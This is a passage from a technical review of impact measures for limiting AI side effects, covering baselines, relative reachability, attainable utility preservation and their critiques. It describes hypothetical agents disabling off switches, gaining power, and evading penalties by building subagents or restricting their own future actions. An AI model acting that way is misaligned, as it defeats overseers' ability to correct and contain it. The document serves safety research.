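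But any action changes something, and small changes can have large effects. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. The election is so close that his vote decides it. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such an election. They therefore compare what one could predict in advance, and they describe the world only by a long list of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one combination of values for these quantities, one version of the penalty is

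R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum is over all combinations. They suggest using millions or even billions of quantities, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

This formula can miss large changes. Suppose a million combinations are equally likely without the AI, and a completely different million are equally likely with it. Each combination's probability changes by only one in a million, so R is one in a million even though the AI has changed everything on the list. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would avoid this problem. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could work, and they suggest several other measures. One checks that knowing whether the AI was on makes little difference to the expected value of any utility function in a large set. This comes close to AUP, which also uses a set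 of other goals but measures how well the agent could achieve them.

### Three baselines

Later work mostly compares three baselines, which Krakovna and colleagues set out together with the behaviour that each can cause:

- The **starting-state baseline** is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The **inaction baseline** is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since it began.
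- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and can do so equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the sushi away to avoid a penalty, a behavior called interference.

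The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the person also eats the sushi in the world where the agent does nothing. But it creates a different problem when the task is to change what would otherwise happen. Suppose a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation on every later step. If the penalty is 1 per step and 15 such steps remain, leaving the vase intact adds a total penalty of 15. The agent can reduce this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, and it keeps the reward it already earned. Undoing one's own effects like this is called offsetting.

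*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase, on the same step that it earns the reward. On the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase safely off the belt, so the agent isn't penalised for leaving it there. It also isn't penalised when the person eats the sushi, because the person would eat it whether or not the agent acts. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline because it doesn't penalise the same action repeatedly or penalise inaction.

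Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline makes a different assumption about what in the environment is worth preserving. The starting-state baseline assumes that the initial arrangement is good. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way, such as a person going to lunch, are good. The stepwise baseline assumes that these processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people do when they work around a robot.

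### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tall building. While the vase is falling, it is still intact, so comparing the present states shows little damage. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing on that step, so the baseline includes the broken vase.

The usual way to account for delayed effects is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The agent runs one rollout from the state its action led to and another from the baseline state, then compares the two. If the agent drops a vase, the vase breaks in the first simulation but not in the second, so the penalty applies as soon as the agent lets go.

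Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later time, which is simple but misses any damage after that. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later times, giving a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ to the state k steps ahead. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, and it will break two steps later. Until then the agent can still pick it up, so the value of being able to use the vase is 1 for two steps and 0 afterwards. At γ = 0.9, this averages 0.19, compared with 1 if the agent had left the vase alone, so the loss is 0.81. If the vase would take 20 steps to break, the loss would be only 0.12. Damage in the distant future therefore counts for little unless γ is close to 1.

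Even with rollouts, an agent may have no reason to prevent damage it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default, so closing the door takes time without reducing the penalty.

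With the inaction baseline, the agent would close the door, because the vase would be intact if the agent had never left the house. Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that offsetting is bad when it undoes an effect that is part of the objective, such as rescuing the vase, and good when it undoes an effect of something the agent did only as a means to the objective, such as opening the door.

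| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Rescued vase | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi away | leaves the vase in safety | closes it |
| Inaction | lets the person eat | puts the vase back to break | closes it |
| Stepwise inaction | lets the person eat | leaves the vase in safety | leaves it open |

None of the three baselines gives the right behaviour in all three cases. Krakovna and colleagues propose using the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent earns reward on every step the vase is safe, rather than once for rescuing it. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. Designers would have to say more about what the task is meant to achieve, but they are better placed to do that than to list side effects.

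Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this proposal. A reward for remaining in the finished state may be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of being there. Some tasks have no finished state because the agent earns reward gradually. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem that needs a new baseline. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) instead suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward, for tasks where rewards are infrequent. After the agent rescues the vase, the comparison would begin with the vase already off the belt.

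### When doing nothing is not neutral

Both inaction baselines also need a sensible definition of "doing nothing". Standing still is usually harmless for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving on a winding road will crash if it lets go of the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues observe that under the stepwise baseline such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better default would be to keep following the road, but this is hard to define without knowing the task.

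A commenter on Vika's post asked whether the baseline should describe what ought to happen. Vika replied that it describes what happens by default and is meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. Specifying what ought to happen would usually require human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. Turner suggested training a less capable policy as the default, so that the baseline would reflect normal behaviour instead of inactivity.

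Chaotic environments cause trouble even if the default is harmless. If moving an arm eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a very different world from inaction. Lindner and colleagues argue that a high λ will then stop the agent from acting at all, while a low λ will allow serious side effects along with the harmless changes. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences, because it can foresee more of these differences. A coarse description like Armstrong and Levinstein's only partly helps, since the weather also affects coarse quantities.

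### From one vase to a hundred

Once the designer has chosen a baseline, a simple way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to it. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps to y under the best policy for getting there. Without discounting, it is simply the highest probability of ever reaching y. The unreachability measure is

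d = 1 − R(current state; baseline state)

This measure equals 1 after any change that makes the baseline permanently unreachable, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent that can't avoid one irreversible action therefore has no further reason to avoid others. In the omelette example, it would receive the same penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. Krakovna and colleagues call this magnitude insensitivity.

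The same thing can happen without any breakage. In one of their gridworlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box to the right, where the agent can still move it later, or take a shorter route that pushes it into a corner permanently. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, because even if it pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability is 1 either way, so the agent takes the shorter route.

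Relative reachability looks at all states instead of only the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. Each term measures how much harder s is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, and is zero if s has become easier to reach. Suppose an environment has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and four require an intact vase. If the agent breaks the vase, it can no longer reach those four states. Without discounting, the penalty is 4/10 = 0.4. If the vase would have broken anyway, the four states are unreachable from the baseline too, and the penalty is zero.

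Relative reachability penalises breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but not in proportion. Suppose each of a hundred vases can be intact or broken, and the state records which ones are intact. Breaking one vase rules out half of all combinations, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and breaking all hundred brings the total to almost exactly 1, only about twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with the help of human feedback, and suitable weights could correct this.

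An impact measure could also penalise a loss of empowerment, but empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not which ones. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, it might still reach as many states as before, in which case it would incur no penalty for destroying the sushi.

Relative reachability takes a lot of computation because it compares every state with every other. An environment with 10,000 states has 100 million pairs, and realistic environments have far more states. The measure also counts only the ability to reach states, and leaves out anything else an agent might value being able to do.

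### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on, supplied by the designer. The agent estimates how well it could do on each of them, and AUP penalizes actions that change this ability. The agent doesn't pursue the auxiliary rewards themselves.

Turner and colleagues justify this by treating reward design as a repeated process in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does and correct their mistakes. A correction comes too late if the agent has already broken expensive equipment, so the agent should keep its ability to earn the correct reward even though nobody has written it down. They argue that this ability often rises and falls with the ability to do other things. For example, spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean factory floor. Protecting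 a range of other goals may therefore protect the correct one too, even if the designers generate the auxiliary rewards at random.

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for auxiliary reward Rᵢ, and let ∅ be the no-op. The penalty adds up the changes compared with doing nothing:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. AUP therefore divides it by a second quantity, which is usually the agent's total ability to earn the auxiliary rewards after a no-op:

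SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

SCALE has to be positive, and the designer can instead use the penalty for some mild action. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

where R is the task reward. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 100 now changes nothing, because PENALTY and SCALE grow together. Multiplying the task reward by 100 does change the balance, and λ has to grow by the same factor to produce the same behaviour.

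In the vase example, suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, each worth 10 after a no-op, and breaking the vase reduces one of them to 4. PENALTY is then 6 and SCALE is 30, so breaking the vase lowers the reward by 0.2λ. The vase breaks at step 2, so discounting at γ = 0.9 reduces this to 0.162λ. If no other step carries a penalty, the short path is worth 0.656 − 0.162λ and the detour remains worth 0.531. The detour is therefore worth more than the short path when λ exceeds about 0.77.

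This threshold depends on how many auxiliary rewards involve the vase. If there were thirty auxiliary rewards, each worth 10 after a no-op, and the vase still affected only one, SCALE would be 300 and λ would have to exceed about 7.7. The designer doesn't need to mention vases, but the penalty is weak if few auxiliary rewards depend on them.

The weight λ can also be too high. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can't earn any auxiliary rewards afterwards, so PENALTY equals SCALE on the last step. The net reward for reaching the goal is then 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 will never finish its task. In the vase example, this final penalty also makes arriving early less valuable, so the robot takes the detour, sparing the vase, and still reaches the goal if λ is between about 0.43 and 1.

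Turner and colleagues say that the weight λ loosely expresses how much the designer suspects the task reward is wrong. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which is safer than raising it after an accident. But the agent may start doing something useful without choosing the careful way to do it.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) use a later version that leaves out SCALE and divides PENALTY by the number of auxiliary rewards. In the vase example, this makes the penalty 2λ instead of 0.2λ, so the threshold without other penalties falls from 0.77 to 0.077. A weight chosen for one version is therefore of little use in the other. Turner et al. also prove that AUP penalises easily reversible actions only lightly, so the agent can still move about.

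*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the penalty to agents that can't observe the full state. The penalty compares how much of each auxiliary reward the agent expects, given its beliefs about the hidden state. One of these rewards can be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The design ranks its safety goals above the task instead of using λ to trade them off against it.

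### Why AUP penalises gains

Relative reachability penalises only losses of reachability, but AUP penalises any change in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards, including an increase. Penalising increases seems odd at first, since it seems harmless for an agent to become better able to do the right thing.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the robot from disabling its off switch. Suppose a person is about to turn the robot off, and the three auxiliary rewards are worth 10 each if it keeps running and 0 if it is off. Disabling the switch leaves the robot's abilities 30 higher than doing nothing would. AUP's PENALTY for this is 30, whereas a penalty on losses alone would be zero and leave the robot free to disable the switch for the sake of its task. In gridworld tests of the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while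 those penalized for any change did not.

The same rule discourages the robot from switching itself off. If it would keep running after a no-op, turning itself off loses 30 and PENALTY is again 30. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts being shut down but has no reason to shut itself down. Penalising gains also covers other ways of acquiring control that would help with many goals. The POWER theorems suggest that acquiring such control is a common means to an end.

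But this protection requires inaction rollouts, because otherwise AUP underestimates the effect of disabling the switch. Suppose an auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step on which the robot is running, so at γ = 0.9 running forever is worth 10. The robot will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it disables the switch immediately, the auxiliary value is 10. If it does nothing on the first step, the auxiliary value is 9, because Qᵢ is calculated assuming optimal behaviour after the first action, which here means disabling the switch on the next step. The penalty is then only 1. In a rollout where the robot keeps doing nothing, it is shut down and the auxiliary value is 0, so the penalty rises to 10.

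Penalising gains also discourages improvements. Krakovna and colleagues note that it can interfere with desirable changes more than penalising losses does. In the open door example, AUP with the stepwise baseline and rollouts penalises the agent for opening the door, because the wind will break the vase. If the agent then closes the door, AUP penalises it a second time, because the vase survives when it would otherwise have broken, and this counts as a gain. AUP would have penalised the agent only once if it had left the door open. A loss-only penalty would not penalise the agent for closing the door, but it wouldn't give it a reason to do so either.

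### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

The future-task method, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do another task in the same place later. An agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it. The method therefore gives the agent an extra reward for being able to complete a future task that it doesn't yet know.

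Each possible future task i is to reach some goal state, and F(i) is its probability. If the agent is in state s and would need N steps to reach that goal, the task is worth γᴺ. The basic extra reward is

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × E[γᴺ]

where β sets the importance of future tasks and E is the expected value. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ on every step before that, as though the task had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β that still allows the agent to complete its current task.

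In the ten-state example, suppose all goals are equally likely and the value of future tasks is not discounted. The sum is then 1 with the vase intact and 0.6 with it broken, and the difference of 0.4 equals the relative reachability penalty. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the method would reward only reversibility.

The basic version has the same problem as the starting-state baseline. A future task might involve the sushi, so the agent has a reason to take it away from the person who is about to eat it. Krakovna and colleagues define interference formally by removing the task reward and checking whether any policy then earns a higher extra reward than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

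Their smallest example has two states. By default, the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and can't return, but the agent can keep it in state 0, from which both states remain reachable. The agent gains by keeping it there if F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). At γ = 0.9, it interferes unless a future task in state 1 is at least ten times as likely as one in state 0.

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. Both agents then try to reach the goal of the future task, and the real agent gets credit only when both have reached it. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the value of the task is γ raised to the larger of the two.

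Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reference agent needs 4 steps. If the real agent also needs 4, it gets the full 0.656, but if its side effects have left it 6 steps from the goal, it gets 0.531. It gets nothing extra for being closer than 4 steps. If the reference agent can't reach the goal at all, because the person has eaten the sushi, the real agent gets zero for the task whatever it does, so it gains nothing by saving the sushi.

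In a deterministic environment, no policy can earn more extra reward than the baseline policy, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues show that in such environments the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability. But like relative reachability, it fails to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If the agent would be shut down by default, the reference agent can't complete any later task, so the real agent loses no extra reward by disabling the switch.

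Chance events make the comparison harder. Suppose a person may walk into the room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person from breaking the vase in those cases, but it also shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. Averaging over both possibilities doesn't distinguish them, so the agent would have to know what would have happened on this occasion. A simulation can show this by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside simulated environments.

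## What impact measures can and cannot replace

An impact measure saves the designer work only if it is easier to specify than the terms it replaces. The designer still has to decide which changes count, what "doing nothing" means and how heavily to weight the penalty. Lindner and colleagues find unsolved problems with all three decisions. Solving several of them requires knowledge of what people want, which the simple reward left out.

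### Which changes matter

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns a reward for its rate of production. An impact measure penalises the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that isn't running. Some possible waste products are toxic and others, such as oxygen, are harmless, but the penalty is the same for a kilogram of either.

Suppose one reaction earns a reward of 10 and releases 1 kg of toxic waste, while another earns 10 and releases 3 kg of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram released, the toxic reaction scores 10 − λ and the harmless one scores 10 − 3λ. The system therefore picks the toxic reaction at every positive λ below 10 and shuts the plant down when λ is above 10.

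The designer could penalise toxicity instead of mass, but that means writing down the missing term. With AUP, the designer could add an auxiliary reward for clean air, though Lindner and colleagues note that people can misspecify these rewards too. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* penalises only harmful changes. The agent identifies these changes from values it estimates in imagined situations, so the protection depends on how accurate those estimates are.

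On AXRP, Krakovna described an example by Stuart Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters only if the water is special in some way. The robot's movements and the splash are the same either way, so the difference depends on what people care about. Krakovna concluded that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values.

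Turner collected objections of this kind in a 2019 online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. It includes a remark by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the agent able to do something useful, all at once. Krakovna's main worry was that random auxiliary rewards would mostly respond to things like the positions of air molecules. An agent that couldn't perceive air molecules would avoid this problem, but it might also fail to notice a poisonous gas.

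Krakovna's best reply is that an impact measure can depend on human values, as long as it is easier to specify than human values as a whole. On AXRP, she suggested describing the world as coarsely as possible while keeping every difference that people care about, such as the colour of a vase. An agent might learn such a description from doing tasks for people. In the 2019 discussion, Daniel Filan suspected that finding the right description would take about as much human input as learning people's values directly, in which case nobody would need the impact measure. Krakovna answered on AXRP that a separate term for low impact could still make the reward easier for people to inspect.

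Krakovna's reply is plausible for a kitchen, where a short list of object types covers most of what can go wrong. It is less convincing for an agent that acts on an economy or a computer network, where the same change can be routine or disastrous depending on whose work it affects.

Lindner and colleagues propose returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities to handle chaotic changes that nobody could predict. If a robot's movements change which days it rains next year but leave the chance of rain on any day at 30%, this comparison shows no impact. A plan to steer a hurricane into a city would change the probabilities and incur a penalty. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021. The method would penalize both welcome and unwelcome changes in the probabilities, so an agent that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would have a reason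 not to use it.

### Harm that doesn't limit the agent

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent can do, so they can miss harm that doesn't affect its own options. Turner has acknowledged that AUP would not register a vase breaking on the other side of the planet. Suppose the agent presses a button that breaks a vase 1,000 steps away. At γ = 0.99, the ability to reach that vase was worth only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so losing it adds almost nothing to the penalty.

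A discount rate of 0.9999 would raise this figure to about 0.9, but distance is only part of the problem, because an agent that runs over a pigeon right in front of it loses almost no options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out more generally that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. It proposes letting the agent pursue its own objective only within a rule against harming a particular recipient. Such a rule covers harm that doesn't reduce the agent's options, but someone has to specify the recipient and what harms them.

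The agent also has to know what state the world is in. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) argues that this requirement limits impact measures to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because advanced agents work in open-ended environments that they can't fully observe. A version of AUP that uses the agent's beliefs about hidden states relaxes the requirement, but it can't penalise damage that the agent doesn't foresee.

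### Unsafe defaults and badly chosen weights

Doing nothing is a dangerous default for a car on a winding road. Lindner and colleagues add that returning to the agent's starting state doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was already moving. Inaction rollouts have a similar flaw. If an agent is about to jump, the rollout simulates it doing nothing once it is in the air, so the agent can't plan its landing and a safe jump looks like a fall.

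Suggested alternatives include having experts write a safe default, or running the simulation with the agent's current policy. An expert could probably write a reasonable default for driving, such as staying in the lane and slowing down, but this takes knowledge of the task, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Simulating the current policy gives a realistic outcome, but it makes the penalty depend on the behaviour it is meant to correct.

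The weight λ is hard to choose even if the default is safe. In the earlier AUP example, the robot spared the vase and finished its task only if λ was between about 0.43 and 1. A designer who starts at 3.2 and lowers λ by 1 each time will go from 1.2, where the robot never finishes, to 0.2, where it breaks the vase. Halving λ each time gives 1.6 and then 0.8, which works. Halving can't skip a range whose upper end is more than twice its lower end, but the designer doesn't know the range in advance, and Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the range can be very small.

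Turner replies that a good impact measure makes the range wide. If every catastrophic plan incurs a penalty at least ten times that of the most disruptive plan people would want, a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it slowly will reach the useful plan long before the catastrophic one. This is right, but it assumes that the measure already separates acceptable plans from catastrophic ones, which the penalty on the chemical plant's waste did not do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts the weight during operation, raising it after observed harm and lowering it after safe actions. This approach suits small, frequent losses better than a single irreversible accident.

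### Tasks that are meant to change the world

Filan described an AI system that finds a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do many things they wouldn't have done if the system had done nothing. In another of his examples, an agent builds a nuclear power plant that pollutes. The designer wants the agent to clean up the pollution but not to cancel out the benefits of the electricity.

Krakovna proposed putting the results people want to keep into the task reward. For a cure, this would mean listing all its good consequences, which she agreed on AXRP would be very difficult. She called restarting the baseline once the task is complete "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer.

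Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone anything caused by reaching the goal and would be free to undo its other effects. This handles both the rescued vase and the open front door correctly, but it requires a causal graph and a task with a clear goal state. It also doesn't separate good consequences of the goal from bad ones. If the goal is a running power plant, both the electricity and the pollution are consequences of the goal.

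Wei Dai, another participant in the 2019 discussion, concluded that a system can't safely do ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget, if it relies for its safety on a measure that aims only to prevent catastrophes. Such a measure allows smaller kinds of damage, so people would have to reserve the system for tasks important enough to justify that damage.

### Ordinary damage and catastrophic gains of power

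Turner accepts much of this because he thinks impact measures have two separate purposes. One is to stop a highly capable system from gaining a catastrophic amount of power. The other is to prevent ordinary damage, such as breaking a vase or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He agrees that preventing ordinary damage requires some information about what people value, but he expected that a clean solution to the power problem would not. Without such a solution, he thought, trying to keep a superhuman agent from causing ordinary damage would be hopeless. His dissertation also treats limited impact and not seeking power as separate aims.

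Turner's hope for impact measures rests on a conjecture that goals in conflict with human interests tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If so, an agent with no reason to seek power would have no reason to cause a catastrophe, and its designers wouldn't need to know what its goal had left out. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* quotes his suggestion that an impact measure might be the first safeguard that "maybe actually stops a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from ruining things", but expresses doubt about this use.

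Krakovna questioned the conjecture with the example of an AI system that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escapes, it could kill most people without making the system any better at designing viruses. A penalty on gains of power would discourage the system from reading biology textbooks, because reading them would make it more capable, but it would not discourage the system from letting a virus escape.

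The system could cause the escape even if it gains nothing from it. The robot gained nothing from the broken vase itself, but it took the route that broke the vase because that saved two steps, and skipping a safety check could save a laboratory time in the same way. Even a perfect restraint on power would therefore leave some catastrophes for other safeguards to prevent.

### Penalising progress towards the agent's own goal

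An agent can also evade a penalty on power by exploiting how AUP measures it. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is for staying switched on, which seems a reasonable proxy for power. The agent could build a machine that limits the agent to its original lifespan if it ever tries to survive for as long as possible. The agent's measured ability to survive would then stay the same, however much power it gained for its actual task.

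In 2020, Turner proposed to close this loophole by using the task reward itself as the auxiliary reward. An agent seeks power because power helps with its task, so the penalty should apply when it becomes better able to do that task. He compared this to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing the factory's production capacity. The final version of the penalty was

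λ × max(V(action) − V(no-op), 0) / (cost of waiting)

V(action) and V(no-op) are the expected optimal values, under the task reward, of the states that follow the action and the no-op. The loss from waiting is the value the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. The penalty excludes immediate reward so that the agent can collect reward without becoming more powerful.

Suppose no action earns an immediate reward and γ = 0.9. Compared with waiting, seizing a building would raise the value of the next state by 10, while walking towards a parcel would raise it by 0.1. Waiting gives up 0.9 × 10 = 9 in discounted value, so the penalty is about 1.11λ for seizing the building and 0.011λ for walking, as Turner intended. But if the agent has no way to seize the building, walking is its best option, so waiting gives up only 0.09 and the penalty for walking rises to about 1.11λ.

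This illustrates an objection by Krakovna, who expected the penalty to work directly against the task. Depending on λ, the agent would either do nothing useful or simply maximise its reward. She also pointed out that penalising only gains in the agent's ability to do its task can't prevent ordinary side effects, since breaking a vase rarely makes an agent more capable. Shah asked whether the factory manager would be allowed to repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or buy better steel. Turner later agreed that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped, though he still thought a better version might exist.

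### Subagents that hold the power

An agent can also keep its own abilities unchanged and build another machine, a subagent, to hold the power. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* sets out this objection, which Armstrong developed in a series of gridworld examples.

In one example, an auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot reaches a red button eight steps from the agent. The agent assembles a second robot from parts and programs it to wait two turns. If the agent hasn't gone for the button by then, the second robot does whatever else the agent programmed it to do. Finishing the robot doesn't change how fast the agent itself could reach the button, so it incurs no penalty. From then on the agent does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the second robot acts without restriction.

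The inaction baseline gives some protection. In another of Armstrong's examples, it penalises the agent for getting closer to the red button than it was at the start, since this would increase its power to press the button. The agent therefore has to take a 28-step detour to its real goal. A subagent can walk straight there in 9 steps, so building one is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19. The subagent can pass close to the button without a penalty because AUP measures what the agent could do, and the agent has given up control of the subagent. The agent has then escaped the limit on its power, although the subagent still can't press the button.

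Relative reachability holds up better with the inaction baseline because it penalises losses. To avoid the penalty, the agent has to keep its own abilities or build a subagent that obeys it. Armstrong therefore concluded that subagents undermine AUP more than relative reachability. This is a serious problem because AUP relies on its penalty on gains to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch.

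A designer could try to count the subagent's abilities as the agent's own, but would first have to define what counts as a subagent. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling towards the goal could serve the same purpose, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could do if it chose differently. If the measure counted what anyone could achieve, including people, the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

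Armstrong found that an agent can also avoid a penalty on its ability to pursue its own goal, even though a helpful subagent increases that ability. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the agent finishes building it on time, but not if the agent finishes a turn late. Working on the subagent and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected reward, so the work incurs no penalty. Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that the underlying problem is an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, but he expected a better design to solve it, as better designs had solved earlier problems.

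These tricks require an agent that understands the penalty and can build a capable machine or start another program that acts for it. A simple agent in a small gridworld can't do this, so an impact measure may restrain it well. Impact measures are least reliable for the highly capable agents that Turner wanted them to restrain. Krakovna warned on AXRP that an impact measure could give developers a false sense of security and lead them to leave out better safeguards.

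### Learning the missing terms

A system could try to learn what its reward leaves out instead of penalising change in general. Several methods do this, each using a different source of information.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the proxy reward as evidence about the true one. It needs a description of the environment the designer had in mind and a range of possible true rewards. If that environment had no vases, a proxy reward that leaves out vases is no evidence about whether they matter. Suppose the agent assigns a 20% probability to the true reward subtracting 1 for breaking a vase and an 80% probability to it subtracting nothing. In the vase example, the short path is then worth 0.656 − 0.81 × 0.2 ≈ 0.494, so the agent takes the detour, worth 0.531. But if the designer's environment contained vases and the designer forgot them,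 the method treats the omission as evidence that vases don't matter.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues developed a method that learns from the state of the world when the agent arrives. According to Lindner and colleagues, the method relies on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Suppose an indifferent person would break the vase on half of their trips across the room, and a careful person on 1% of theirs. After ten trips, the vase would still be intact about 0.1% of the time with the indifferent person and 90% of the time with the careful one. Finding it intact therefore multiplies the odds that the person cares about it by more than 900.

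This method works without asking people questions or getting their feedback, but it needs a model of how they act and what they could have changed. Krakovna gave it as an example of an impact measure that depends on human values but is easier to obtain than a full account of them. The method can't learn much about a newly arrived vase, or about situations that people have never faced.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed in 2018 that the agent ask a human overseer which features of the environment it may change. Lindner and colleagues say their method chooses the most informative questions. For example, an agent that could save time only by breaking a vase or scratching the floor has no reason to ask about the curtains. The method needs a list of features and a person who can answer correctly. If the list omits a waste product's toxicity, the agent can't ask about it. Saisubramanian and colleagues'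 method learns a separate penalty from feedback and has a similar limitation, because people can only object to damage they notice.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues have the agent consider how its actions affect the future rewards that other agents in the environment can expect. A vase on the other side of the planet can then matter because its owner wants to use it, even if the agent never would. The method can also discourage the agent from taking control away from people, if it counts what those people lose. The method requires information about who else is affected, what they might want and how they are likely to act. Mistakes about any of these could lead the agent to protect the wrong things.

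Lindner and colleagues also suggest combining impact measures with human feedback. Instead of lowering the reward, a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask the designer before it acts. The impact measure would only have to flag the bucket beside the pool, and a person could say whether the water matters. This requires someone to be available before the bucket falls. In an environment where most actions have large effects, the agent would also ask so often that it would get little done.

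## Controlled experiments with small reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers have tested impact measures in small artificial worlds, where they know in advance what damage the agent can do. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and the agents are tiny by present standards. Some store a separate number for each combination of state and action, and others use small neural networks. Much of the research has since moved to language-model agents, but the older experiments are still useful because researchers could change one part of an impact measure at a time and see the effect.

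### A score that the agent never sees

The experiments share a design that Krakovna and colleagues trace to the *AI Safety Gridworlds* suite of 2017. The agent trains on a proxy reward, while the researchers keep a second score that also counts the side effect. The agent never observes this score, which stands in for the true reward.

In the five gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, the agent usually earns a proxy reward of 1 for reaching a goal, whether or not it causes a side effect on the way. The hidden score subtracts 2 if the agent causes the side effect. Reaching the goal without the side effect therefore scores 1, doing nothing scores 0, and reaching the goal with the side effect scores −1.

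### Sushi, Vase and Box

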